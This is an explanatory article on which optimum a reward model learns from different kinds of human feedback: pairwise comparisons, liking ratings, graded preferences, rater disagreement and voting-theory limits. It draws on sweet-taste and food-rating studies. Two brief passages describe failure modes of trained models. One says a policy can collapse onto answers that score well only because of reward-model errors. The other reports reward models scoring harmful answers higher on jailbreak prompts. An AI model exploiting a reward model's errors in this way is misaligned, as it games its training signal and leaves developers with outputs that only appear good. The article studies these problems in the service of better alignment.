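# Which human feedback reward models should be trained on, and how the best response differs by type of feedback

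## What does a reward model learn from people, and what is its optimum?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. People cannot read every response produced during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model predicts how they would judge the rest.

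The form of those judgements has changed. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes work from the 2000s in which people gave software agents numerical rewards. Researchers later moved to comparisons, which are easier to give but carry less information, and by 2022 developers were applying that approach to large language models. The judgement a reward model learns to predict is its feedback target, and the choice of target largely determines which response will score highest.

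### From a prompt to a trained policy

The best-known early recipe comes from InstructGPT, a set of models OpenAI trained before ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI began with a language model that could only continue text and used about 10,000 examples to teach it to answer questions. OpenAI then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and used that reward model to train the policy on 31,000 prompts.

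Suppose a user asks a language model how to descale a kettle. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks the better one. To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. They then train the whole model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

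At this stage, the reward model can end up learning to predict something different from what the rater answered. Lambert reports that some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-step scale, from much better to much worse, and then kept only the direction. UltraFeedback turned ratings of single responses into pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a randomly drawn lower one. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap in score where raters saw a wider gap in quality, but dropped this for Llama 3 after the gains shrank with scale.

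With the reward model fixed, training of the policy starts. The policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes answers of that kind more or less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over responses generated by the policy, of the response's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to raise the score.

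The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained, and without it the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this. With an ordinary reward model, the policy performed much better when trained with the penalty than without it. With a reward model built to score unfamiliar responses conservatively, the policy did better without the penalty. So the need for a penalty seems to depend on how reliable the reward model's scores are for responses that no rater has judged.

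Practice has changed since InstructGPT. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models also omit it. He links the change to rewards from programs that check whether an answer is correct, which are much harder to exploit in training than a reward model. Nobody has an equivalent program for checking whether an answer is too long or too cold, so scores for qualities like these still have to come from somebody's judgement.

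### The optimum, and the response the policy reaches

A reward model's optimum is the response it scores highest. A single attribute, meaning one describable quality of a response such as its length, can also have an optimum. The optimal length is the one that scores highest when everything else about the response stays the same.

A trained policy does not simply produce the optimum. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

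probability of y under the best policy = (1/Z) × probability of y under the starting model × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response thus keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose that the starting model can give three answers to the kettle question, with scores of 0, 1 and 3. The formula gives these probabilities:

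| Answer | Score | Starting model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 65% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 33% | 47% | 1% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 2% | 12% | 99% |

Answer C is the optimum in every column because the reward model is the same throughout, but at β = 1 the policy gives answer B most often and answer C only about one time in eight. An answer that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Real training only approximates the formula, since nobody can list all possible responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that algorithms instead sample some responses, score them and update the policy step by step. Training pushes the policy toward the optimum, and β strongly affects how far it moves. A badly placed optimum may therefore do little harm when the penalty is strong but a good deal when it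 is weak.

If responses are short enough, researchers can find a reward model's optimum by scoring every possible response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word, and the models' vocabularies held between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. "LOVE" scored highest on one model, and "freedom" scored highest on another from the same developer. Fine-tuned language models were most likely to answer with common words such as "The" and "A", though the researchers acknowledge that a differently worded prompt might have made the two kinds of result more similar.

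These are optima among one-token answers only, and a search over full paragraphs could give different results. The study still gives reason not to treat an optimum as a pure record of what raters wanted. Christian and colleagues found that the pretrained model underneath a reward model helped explain how it ranked tokens, even after they controlled for the reward model's rank on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Most of the ten reward models also tended to score frequent English words higher.

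### Four questions about one answer

In the kettle example, the chatbot has replied with 180 words of friendly instructions, and a developer wants a person to judge the reply. The developer can choose from four questions, each of which yields a different feedback target.

| Feedback target | Question to the rater |
|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Which is better, this answer or the other one? |
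| Overall liking | How much do you like this answer, from 1 to 9? |
| Just-about-right judgement | Is this answer too short, about right or too long? |
| Ideal point | How long is this answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and where on that scale would your ideal answer be? |

Only the pairwise question needs a second reply for comparison. Overall liking and pairwise preference both rate the whole reply, so a rater who marks it down for length and a rater who marks it down for tone may give identical labels. The just-about-right and ideal-point questions name the attribute being rated. The ideal-point question also includes an intensity rating, which records how much of the attribute is present. This rating becomes a judgement of quality only when the rater also says where the ideal lies.

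Developers of language models adopted paired comparison from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement. Liking scales and just-about-right scales come from food and consumer research, where a manufacturer needs to know whether to put more or less sugar in a drink. The idea of an ideal point goes back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who modeled preference data by placing people and objects on the same scale and assuming that each person prefers whatever is nearest to them.

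### Rising curves and single-peaked curves

For some attributes, such as factual accuracy, more is nearly always better. No reader of the kettle instructions would want them to be less correct. Readers may tire of the qualifications and detail in a very accurate answer, but detail is a separate attribute. Length, formality and warmth each have an interior optimum, a best level somewhere between too little and too much. A ten-word answer on descaling leaves out the rinsing, and a thousand-word answer makes that step hard to find. An answer can also be too formal or too casual, and too curt or too gushing.

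If we plot how much people like a response against how accurate it is, the curve rises and may flatten but never falls, so the optimum is as much accuracy as a response can have. The curve for warmth rises to a peak and then falls, so the optimum is the amount of warmth at the peak.

Food researchers have measured such curves. In *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019) had 148 young adults taste water and seven sugar solutions of up to 1 mole per litre (1 M) and rate how much they liked each from −50 to +50. Three patterns covered 92% of the participants. Liking rose with sweetness for 44 people, fell for 22, and peaked at 0.25 M for almost half of the sample. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* reports the same three patterns in samples from Britain and the United States.

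A smaller experiment, in *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, supplies figures for both shapes. The researchers divided 100 people into 28 sweet-likers and 72 sweet-dislikers:

| Sugar concentration | 0.05 M | 0.10 M | 0.21 M | 0.42 M | 0.83 M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean liking, 28 sweet-likers | −7.6 | −5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| Mean liking, 72 sweet-dislikers | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | −16.4 |

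The researchers sorted people by how much they liked the strongest solution, so the gap in the last column is partly a result of that sorting. The shapes of the curves are more informative, as is the similarity between the two groups' ratings of sweetness intensity at every concentration. Intensity ratings alone would therefore not have shown that the groups differed in how much they liked the sweetness.

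The range of samples also matters. If the experiment had stopped at 0.21 M, liking would have risen with sugar in both groups, and the data would not have shown that one group's liking fell at higher concentrations. A reward model is limited in the same way by its candidate set, the responses that raters saw and compared.

All of this evidence concerns sugar. It is reasonable to suppose that answer length or warmth follows similar curves, but the tasting studies do not test this. They also suggest that an optimum found in one setting may not hold in another. *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* measured liking for chocolate pudding at different levels of sugar and found no distinct group of sweet-dislikers, unlike the studies that used sugar water. The groups agreed most at 119 grams of sugar per kilogram, although people with a single-peaked curve were also satisfied with 83. If the best amount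 of sugar depends on the food or drink it is in, we probably can't infer much about the best length for an answer about inheritance tax from the best length for one about kettles.

### The question asked and the person asked

A label depends on the question the rater was asked. A rater can prefer a 180-word answer to a 400-word one and also mark both as too long, without either label being mistaken. But the preference gives a reward model evidence only about which answer was better, and Lambert stresses that a chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives shown. It may also matter whether the question asks for the best or the worst. Christian and colleagues found that their reward models separated positive words more finely when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and on average separated negative words more finely when it asked for the worst. They suggest that always asking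 raters which response is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the question they asked raters.

A label depends just as much on the person who gives it. When the two groups of tasters are combined in proportion to their numbers, mean liking peaks at 0.21 M, a solution that the 28 sweet-likers rated far below the strongest one. If the proportions were reversed, the peak would move to 0.83 M, even though nobody's taste had changed. Training also changes labels. Marques, Correia and colleagues (2022) report in *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* that, in food research, trained panellists measure more accurately, while untrained people come closer to what consumers perceive. According to Jiang and colleagues, most raters of language models are crowdworkers or volunteers with little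 knowledge of the research. They warn that differences among raters, and between raters and researchers, can badly degrade the feedback.

A developer therefore has to choose the question together with the people who will answer it, and outsiders can rarely check either choice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

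## What optimum does pairwise preference define?

Pairwise training data contain no scores, only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two with this formula:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns a gap d of any size into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimise

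loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

### From choice frequencies to scores

Suppose a chatbot has given three answers to the kettle question, of 100, 180 and 400 words, and 100 raters judge each pair:

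| Comparison | Votes | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 180 words against 100 words | 73–27 | ln(73/27) = 0.99 |
| 180 words against 400 words | 88–12 | ln(88/12) = 1.99 |
| 100 words against 400 words | 73–27 | ln(73/27) = 0.99 |

If a reward model scores the 180-word answer d higher than the 100-word answer, its loss on those 100 votes is −73 log σ(d) − 27 log σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.73, which gives d ≈ 0.99. For any pair taken alone, the best-fitting difference in score is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

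If the 180-word answer scores 0, its win rates against the other two answers give the 100-word answer a score of −0.99 and the 400-word answer a score of −1.99. Those scores imply that the 100-word answer should beat the 400-word answer 73% of the time, which matches the votes. One set of scores therefore fits all the votes, and the optimum is the 180-word answer. If the raters had split evenly between the 100-word and 400-word answers, no three scores could have matched all three win rates.

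Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when such a fit is possible. One sufficient condition concerns the way a dataset came about. If the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses come independently from another, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, and a response's score is

r(x, y) = log(probability of y among chosen responses / probability of y among rejected responses)

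Developers can create this situation deliberately by having one language model write the "good" answers and another write the "bad" ones. The optimum is then the answer most typical of the first model relative to the second, whether or not a person would like it best.

### Why the winner may still be a bad answer

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the loss. Scores of 10, 9.01 and 8.01 would therefore fit the kettle votes just as well as 0, −0.99 and −1.99. In a reward model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so a kettle answer that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 2.

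This also means the labels don't show whether the winning answer is acceptable. If all three kettle answers failed to say that the kettle should be rinsed afterwards, raters might still divide exactly as in the table, because the 180-word answer would still be the best of the three. The reward model would then learn the same differences as it would from three good answers.

Policy training doesn't depend on the constant either. In the formula for the best policy, adding c to the reward multiplies every exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Not knowing the constant matters when a developer wants to use the score as a standard, for example to decide whether the best available answer is good enough to send. Comparing that answer with a reply such as "I don't know" could help, but only if the candidate set included such a reply.

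### When raters disagree

The raters in the kettle example behaved like one slightly inconsistent person. Real raters want different things, and a reward model usually has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". They proved how hidden context affects the Bradley–Terry fit.

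Take the same three answers and a different group of 100 raters. Sixty want something quick, so they rank the answers 100, 180, 400. The other forty would ideally like about 260 words, so they rank them 180, 400, 100. Everyone votes consistently. Fitting the scores gives 0.31 to the 180-word answer, 0 to the 100-word answer and −1.24 to the 400-word answer:

| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Share the fitted scores predict |
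|---|---|---|
| 100 words over 180 words | 60% | 42% |
| 100 words over 400 words | 60% | 78% |
| 180 words over 400 words | 100% | 82% |

The optimum is the 180-word answer, even though the 100-word answer beats it by 60 votes to 40 and is the favourite of most raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair equally often, and the scores can take any values, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rates, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. The 180-word answer wins 70% of its comparisons, the 100-word answer 60% and the 400-word answer 20%. The 180-word answer comes first because every rater prefers it to the 400-word answer. If the 400-word answer weren't in the candidate set, the 100-word answer would come first.

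Raising one response's score slightly changes the loss at a rate equal to the response's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the two must be equal at the minimum. In the table, the predictions for the 100-word answer are 42% and 78%, which average to its actual win rate of 60%. A response with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win totals. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists, and the order stays the same. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that for given average win rates, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the greatest total entropy, which means that using them assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

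When raters see some pairs more often than others, the simple Borda rule no longer holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is then the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the kettle example, if raters compared the 100-word and 180-word answers more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, the 100-word answer would become the optimum. A developer's rule for choosing pairs can therefore determine which answer is optimal, even when raters' opinions stay the same.

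The Borda count also limits how much a strong opinion can matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile among the candidates across raters, so someone who loathes the lowest-ranked answer has no more influence than someone who merely likes it least. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, though the information would inconvenience them only slightly and could be very valuable to a minority. The comparisons therefore favour leaving it out, even though including it would have the greater average benefit.

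They also tested the theorem in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value to everyone equalled its number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value therefore equals the number throughout and is highest at 1, but the Borda count peaks just below 0.8. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

Pairwise preferences and average benefit give the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, and the variation satisfies a mild technical condition. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can recover the average-benefit order in every case from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. As in voting, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty raters who wanted a quick answer claimed to prefer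 the 400-word answer to the 180-word one, the 100-word answer would win.

Hidden context can come from the question as well as from the person. HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, contains comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response and others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

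| Training data | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of that range. The best version cut the 25.1% to 13.4% and agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. So some of the lost information can be recovered, at least when the answers to two questions conflict as clearly as they do here. A simpler precaution would be to record which question each rater answered.

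### Majorities and unanimous groups

A Bradley–Terry fit can give the higher score to the answer that most raters rank lower, as the kettle example shows. But if every rater ranks one answer above another, the fit scores it higher too, provided that raters have consistent rankings, they compare all pairs equally often, and the scores can take any value. Each rater who ranks the first answer above the second also ranks it above everything they rank below the second, so the first answer wins more comparisons and gets a higher score.

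That protection can disappear when the reward function has a restricted form. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. It builds on a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the same whenever a majority prefers it, provided that the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Ge and colleagues showed that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both.

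If word count is the only feature, a linear reward must either always rise or always fall with length. It can rank the 100-word answer or the 400-word answer first, but never the 180-word answer, even if every rater prefers it. Only two of the six possible orders of these answers are available. Adding the square of the word count as a second feature would fix this case by allowing a peak in the middle, but Nasipuri and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that polynomial rewards of limited degree can still violate both requirements.

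As a remedy, Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate adjustment to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the requirements. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of those preferences to break it. The resulting scores also satisfy Condorcet consistency, which requires that a response that beats every other in a majority vote come first. In the divided kettle group, that response is the 100-word answer.

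An adjustment for one response can't be used to score a new one, so they also developed a version that keeps only the linear part and trades off the size of the adjustments against the number of violations. On one dataset of real preferences, this linear reward broke the requirements 16.12% less often than a linear reward fitted in the usual way, which is a moderate gain. The impossibility results assume fixed features, whereas a reward model built from a language model learns its features during training, so it may not fail in the same way or as often.

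### When choice frequencies reveal strength

Votes can reveal how much better one response is, but only if the raters are inconsistent enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small difference in quality produces a mixture of wins and losses, and the proportions show how large it is. Large differences produce hardly any losses:

| Score lead | Chance of winning | Expected losses in 100 comparisons |
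|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 27 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03 |

With 100 votes, we can easily distinguish a reward gap of 1 from a gap of 2, but we can't reliably distinguish 6 from 8, because both usually produce a unanimous vote. If one response wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, so the gap stays finite only if something else in training limits it.

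The same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic. An alternative, identity preference optimization, aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This prevents the gap from growing without limit, but the developer chooses its size, so it doesn't measure how strongly people preferred the chosen response.

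Most datasets don't have 100 votes per pair, and in large-scale RLHF raters typically judge each comparison only once (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). A reward model has to infer how strong a preference is from similar comparisons elsewhere in the data. If raters choose 180-word answers over 400-word answers on most but not all household questions, the model can learn a moderate difference in reward, although some of the apparent inconsistency may come from differences between the questions.

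A vote of 60 to 40 is also ambiguous. It could come from 100 people who each find one answer slightly better and sometimes pick the other, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same choice frequencies. It therefore fits several reward functions, so that the share of functions preferring a response matches the share of raters who do. For the divided kettle group, two functions are enough. One, with a weight of 60%, ranks the answers 100, 180, 400 from best to worst, and the other, with a weight of 40%, ranks them 180, 400, 100. Together they reproduce every vote exactly, but they have different optima.

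Halpern and colleagues prove that a small collection of reward functions can always come close to the true frequencies, and in their experiments such collections had lower error than the best possible single reward function. Each function produces its own policy. A developer could show users several answers, choose a policy to suit a user's stated preference, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Using several policies preserves the disagreement that a single score averages away, though someone still has to decide which answer each user receives.

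### How much average benefit can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much worse off users can be when information about preference strength is lost. It assigns each user a value between 0 and 1 for every response, and assumes that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve to the average value that the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the highest achievable average value.

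The results depend on how consistently people choose. Let s be the number that multiplies the difference in a user's values before it enters the logistic function, so that a larger s means less random choice. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5 this comes to about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that 9.2% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The minority chooses the special response almost every time, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison is tied. But the special response has an average value of 0.092, against 0.036 for the others. A minority user's preference is 25 times as strong as a majority user's but has only about ten times as much effect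 on the votes, because the probability of a choice can't exceed 100%.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning searches for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of reducing the votes to a single score. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, and nothing restricts how far the policy can move, the policy always gives that response. For the divided kettle group, that is the 100-word answer, whereas the Bradley–Terry optimum is the 180-word one.

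| Method | Distortion at s = 5, policy free to move | Policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | At most 2.5 | At most 2.5 |
| Standard RLHF | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning achieves the best guarantee available, and standard RLHF does worse. DPO has the same bounds as standard RLHF in this analysis. The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the candidate set and the responses the policy can realistically give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which the starting model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each fares against C, and hardly at all on how they fare against each other. A policy that has to stay close to the starting model can't realistically give C, so it must choose between A and B using scores that may rank them wrongly. When the two responses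 in each pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of standard RLHF can be unlimited even for a fixed s.

These are worst cases from examples that Gölz and colleagues built to be difficult, so they don't show that a typical chatbot loses this much. They also don't establish whether the exponential loss can occur when the comparisons come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses. The practical lesson for developers using standard RLHF is to collect comparisons between responses that the policy is likely to give. Nash learning is less sensitive to the choice of pairs, but it still can't recover strengths of preference that the votes don't contain.

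### Asking for stronger and weaker preferences

An obvious response is to ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, as Meta did for its Llama models. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same, and discarded comparisons rated at the other two levels.

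Liu and colleagues show how to keep the levels by giving each label a number z between 0 and 1. The loss for a comparison between y₁ and y₂ becomes

−z log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

With z = 1 or z = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A tie has z = 0.5, which pulls the scores together. If "slightly better" has z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap. An outright "better" still has z = 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

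Raters need to understand what the numbers mean. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This makes the label easy to use in the formula, but it asks raters to predict other people's votes instead of reporting how strongly they feel. A rater can be sure that everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake and still think the mistake hardly matters.

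In their experiments, finer labels helped mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |

On data similar to the training set, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues generated the graded labels from the scores of a larger reward model, not from human ratings, and used a method that guaranteed the labels were right on average. The experiment shows that finer labels can help if they are accurate, but it does not show whether people can supply them.

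Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank, a method that needs only the order of preference strengths, on human data. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger ones. It can sort each rater's comparisons as a separate group, so that a quick rater isn't mistaken for a decisive one. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix comparisons that have strength information with others that don't.

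They tried three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per comparison, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

| Signal of strength | Result compared with the Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Rater's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
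| Time taken to respond | Poor |

ResponseRank matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons when it used agreement as the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed as a signal because raters also had to answer other questions, which obscured how long the choice itself took. They attribute the small gain from stated strength partly to noise in people's reports and partly to an imbalance between "slight" and "clear" labels, which limited the rankings they could build. The method also discards ties, which are evidence of a small difference. Better reward models seemed to produce better policies in small simulated control tasks, but nobody has yet shown this for ResponseRank in large-scale language model training.

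Agreement among raters is also an imperfect substitute for strength of preference. If people share the same tastes and sometimes make mistakes, a vote of four to none probably does indicate a larger difference than three to one. But if tastes differ, it may just mean that all four raters came from the majority. In the Pell Grant example, four well-off raters would agree that the chatbot should leave the grant out, and ResponseRank would treat their mild preference as a strong one. Raters' own labels of how strongly they prefer an answer are closer to what a developer wants to know, but the evidence that they improve a reward model is still weak. Even an accurate label would only show how far apart two answers are in quality, since one can be much better than the other when both are unusable.

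## What optimum does an overall liking score define?

If a rater scores two answers about kettles 3 and 2 out of 9, we learn which is better and that neither is very good. A comparison would show only which is better. Food researchers have collected such ratings for about 75 years, mostly on a scale that the US Army developed to plan canteen menus.

Lim (2011), in *Hedonic scaling*, traces the 9-point hedonic scale to 1947, when an army food institute wanted something less cumbersome than paired comparisons. Tasters choose one of nine phrases, from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely", and researchers convert the phrases to numbers from 1 to 9. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2014), in *The 9-point hedonic scale and hedonic ranking in food science*, add that the developers originally had eleven phrases, which didn't fit on a typed page.

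Ratings of AI responses are usually simpler. A thumbs up or down has two levels, a star rating usually has five, and a slider may run from 1 to 100, as it did in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Each records one verdict on the whole answer, but unlike the army's scale, these scales rarely have a phrase for every level.

### Average liking and acceptability

The simplest reward model for ratings predicts the number that the rater gave. Developers can fit it by minimising the squared error:

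loss = Σ (r(x, y) − s)²

where s is a rater's score for response y, and the sum runs over all ratings. Suppose three people give the same answer 9, 9 and 4. If the model predicts r, the loss changes with r at the rate 2[(r − 9) + (r − 9) + (r − 4)], which is zero at r = 22/3, or about 7.3. This is the mean of the three ratings, and the same calculation works for any number of them. The optimum is therefore the response with the highest average liking. When a response has only one rating, the model in effect averages over responses that resemble it.

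A developer may care more about whether people find an answer acceptable. In that case, the developer picks a threshold, such as 6 ("like slightly"), and sets a to 1 if a rating reaches it and to 0 if not. The reward model then predicts a probability p, using

loss = −Σ [a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest when p equals the share of ratings that reach the threshold, so the optimum is the response that the most people find acceptable.

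The two optima can differ. Take the divided kettle group again, in which sixty raters want something quick and forty would like about 260 words, and suppose they give these ratings:

| Answer | 60 quick readers | 40 other readers | Mean rating | Share giving 6 or more | Share giving 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 180 words | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 100% | 40% |
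| 400 words | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 40% | 0% |

The 100-word answer has the highest average, although forty people mildly dislike it. Everyone at least slightly likes the 180-word answer, so it is the optimum if the threshold is 6. Raising the threshold to 7 makes the 100-word answer the optimum again. A threshold model also gives no extra reward for making an adequate answer excellent if everyone already accepts it.

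Mean ratings depend on how strongly people feel. If the forty readers rated the 100-word answer 2 instead of 4, its mean would fall to 6.2 and the 180-word answer would overtake it. But nobody's ranking would change, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give the same scores. In the Pell Grant example, accounting for strength of feeling would let a minority's large benefit outweigh the majority's slight inconvenience.

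With thumbs up and down, the distinction disappears, because if we code them as 1 and 0, the mean is the share of people who gave a thumbs up. But each rater sets their own threshold for giving a thumbs up, and the developer doesn't know what it is.

*The Hedonext Method* (Guinard, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) compared average liking with something close to an acceptability rule. In the study, 141 regular users of olive oil rated eight oils on the nine-point scale. Another 139 tasted the oils one at a time, stopped when one satisfied them and took that oil home. They could not go back to an earlier oil. Oil 8 came first in both groups, with a mean rating of 6.69 and 33 of the 139 choices. Oil 6 had the second-highest mean rating, but people chose it less often than oils 4 and 1.

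Guinard and colleagues suggest that the forced choice may discriminate better than ratings do. Chance differences between the two groups could also explain the change in order, since even oils 8 and 6 did not differ significantly in mean rating. The choices also reflected more than satisfaction, because anyone who reached the eighth oil had to take it. Those cases made up 28% of choices, although leaving them out barely changed the results.

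### Can a rating show how good an answer is?

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, squared error fixes the level of the scores, because the scores have to match the ratings. If all three kettle answers left out the rinsing, we would expect all three ratings to fall. A developer could therefore withhold any answer with a predicted rating below 6, or look for kinds of prompt on which even the best answer scores badly.

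The width of the rating scale also affects policy training. Stretching ratings from a 1–9 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies every difference in score by 12.5, which has the same effect as dividing β by 12.5. If the developer doesn't raise β to match, the policy can move much further from the starting model.

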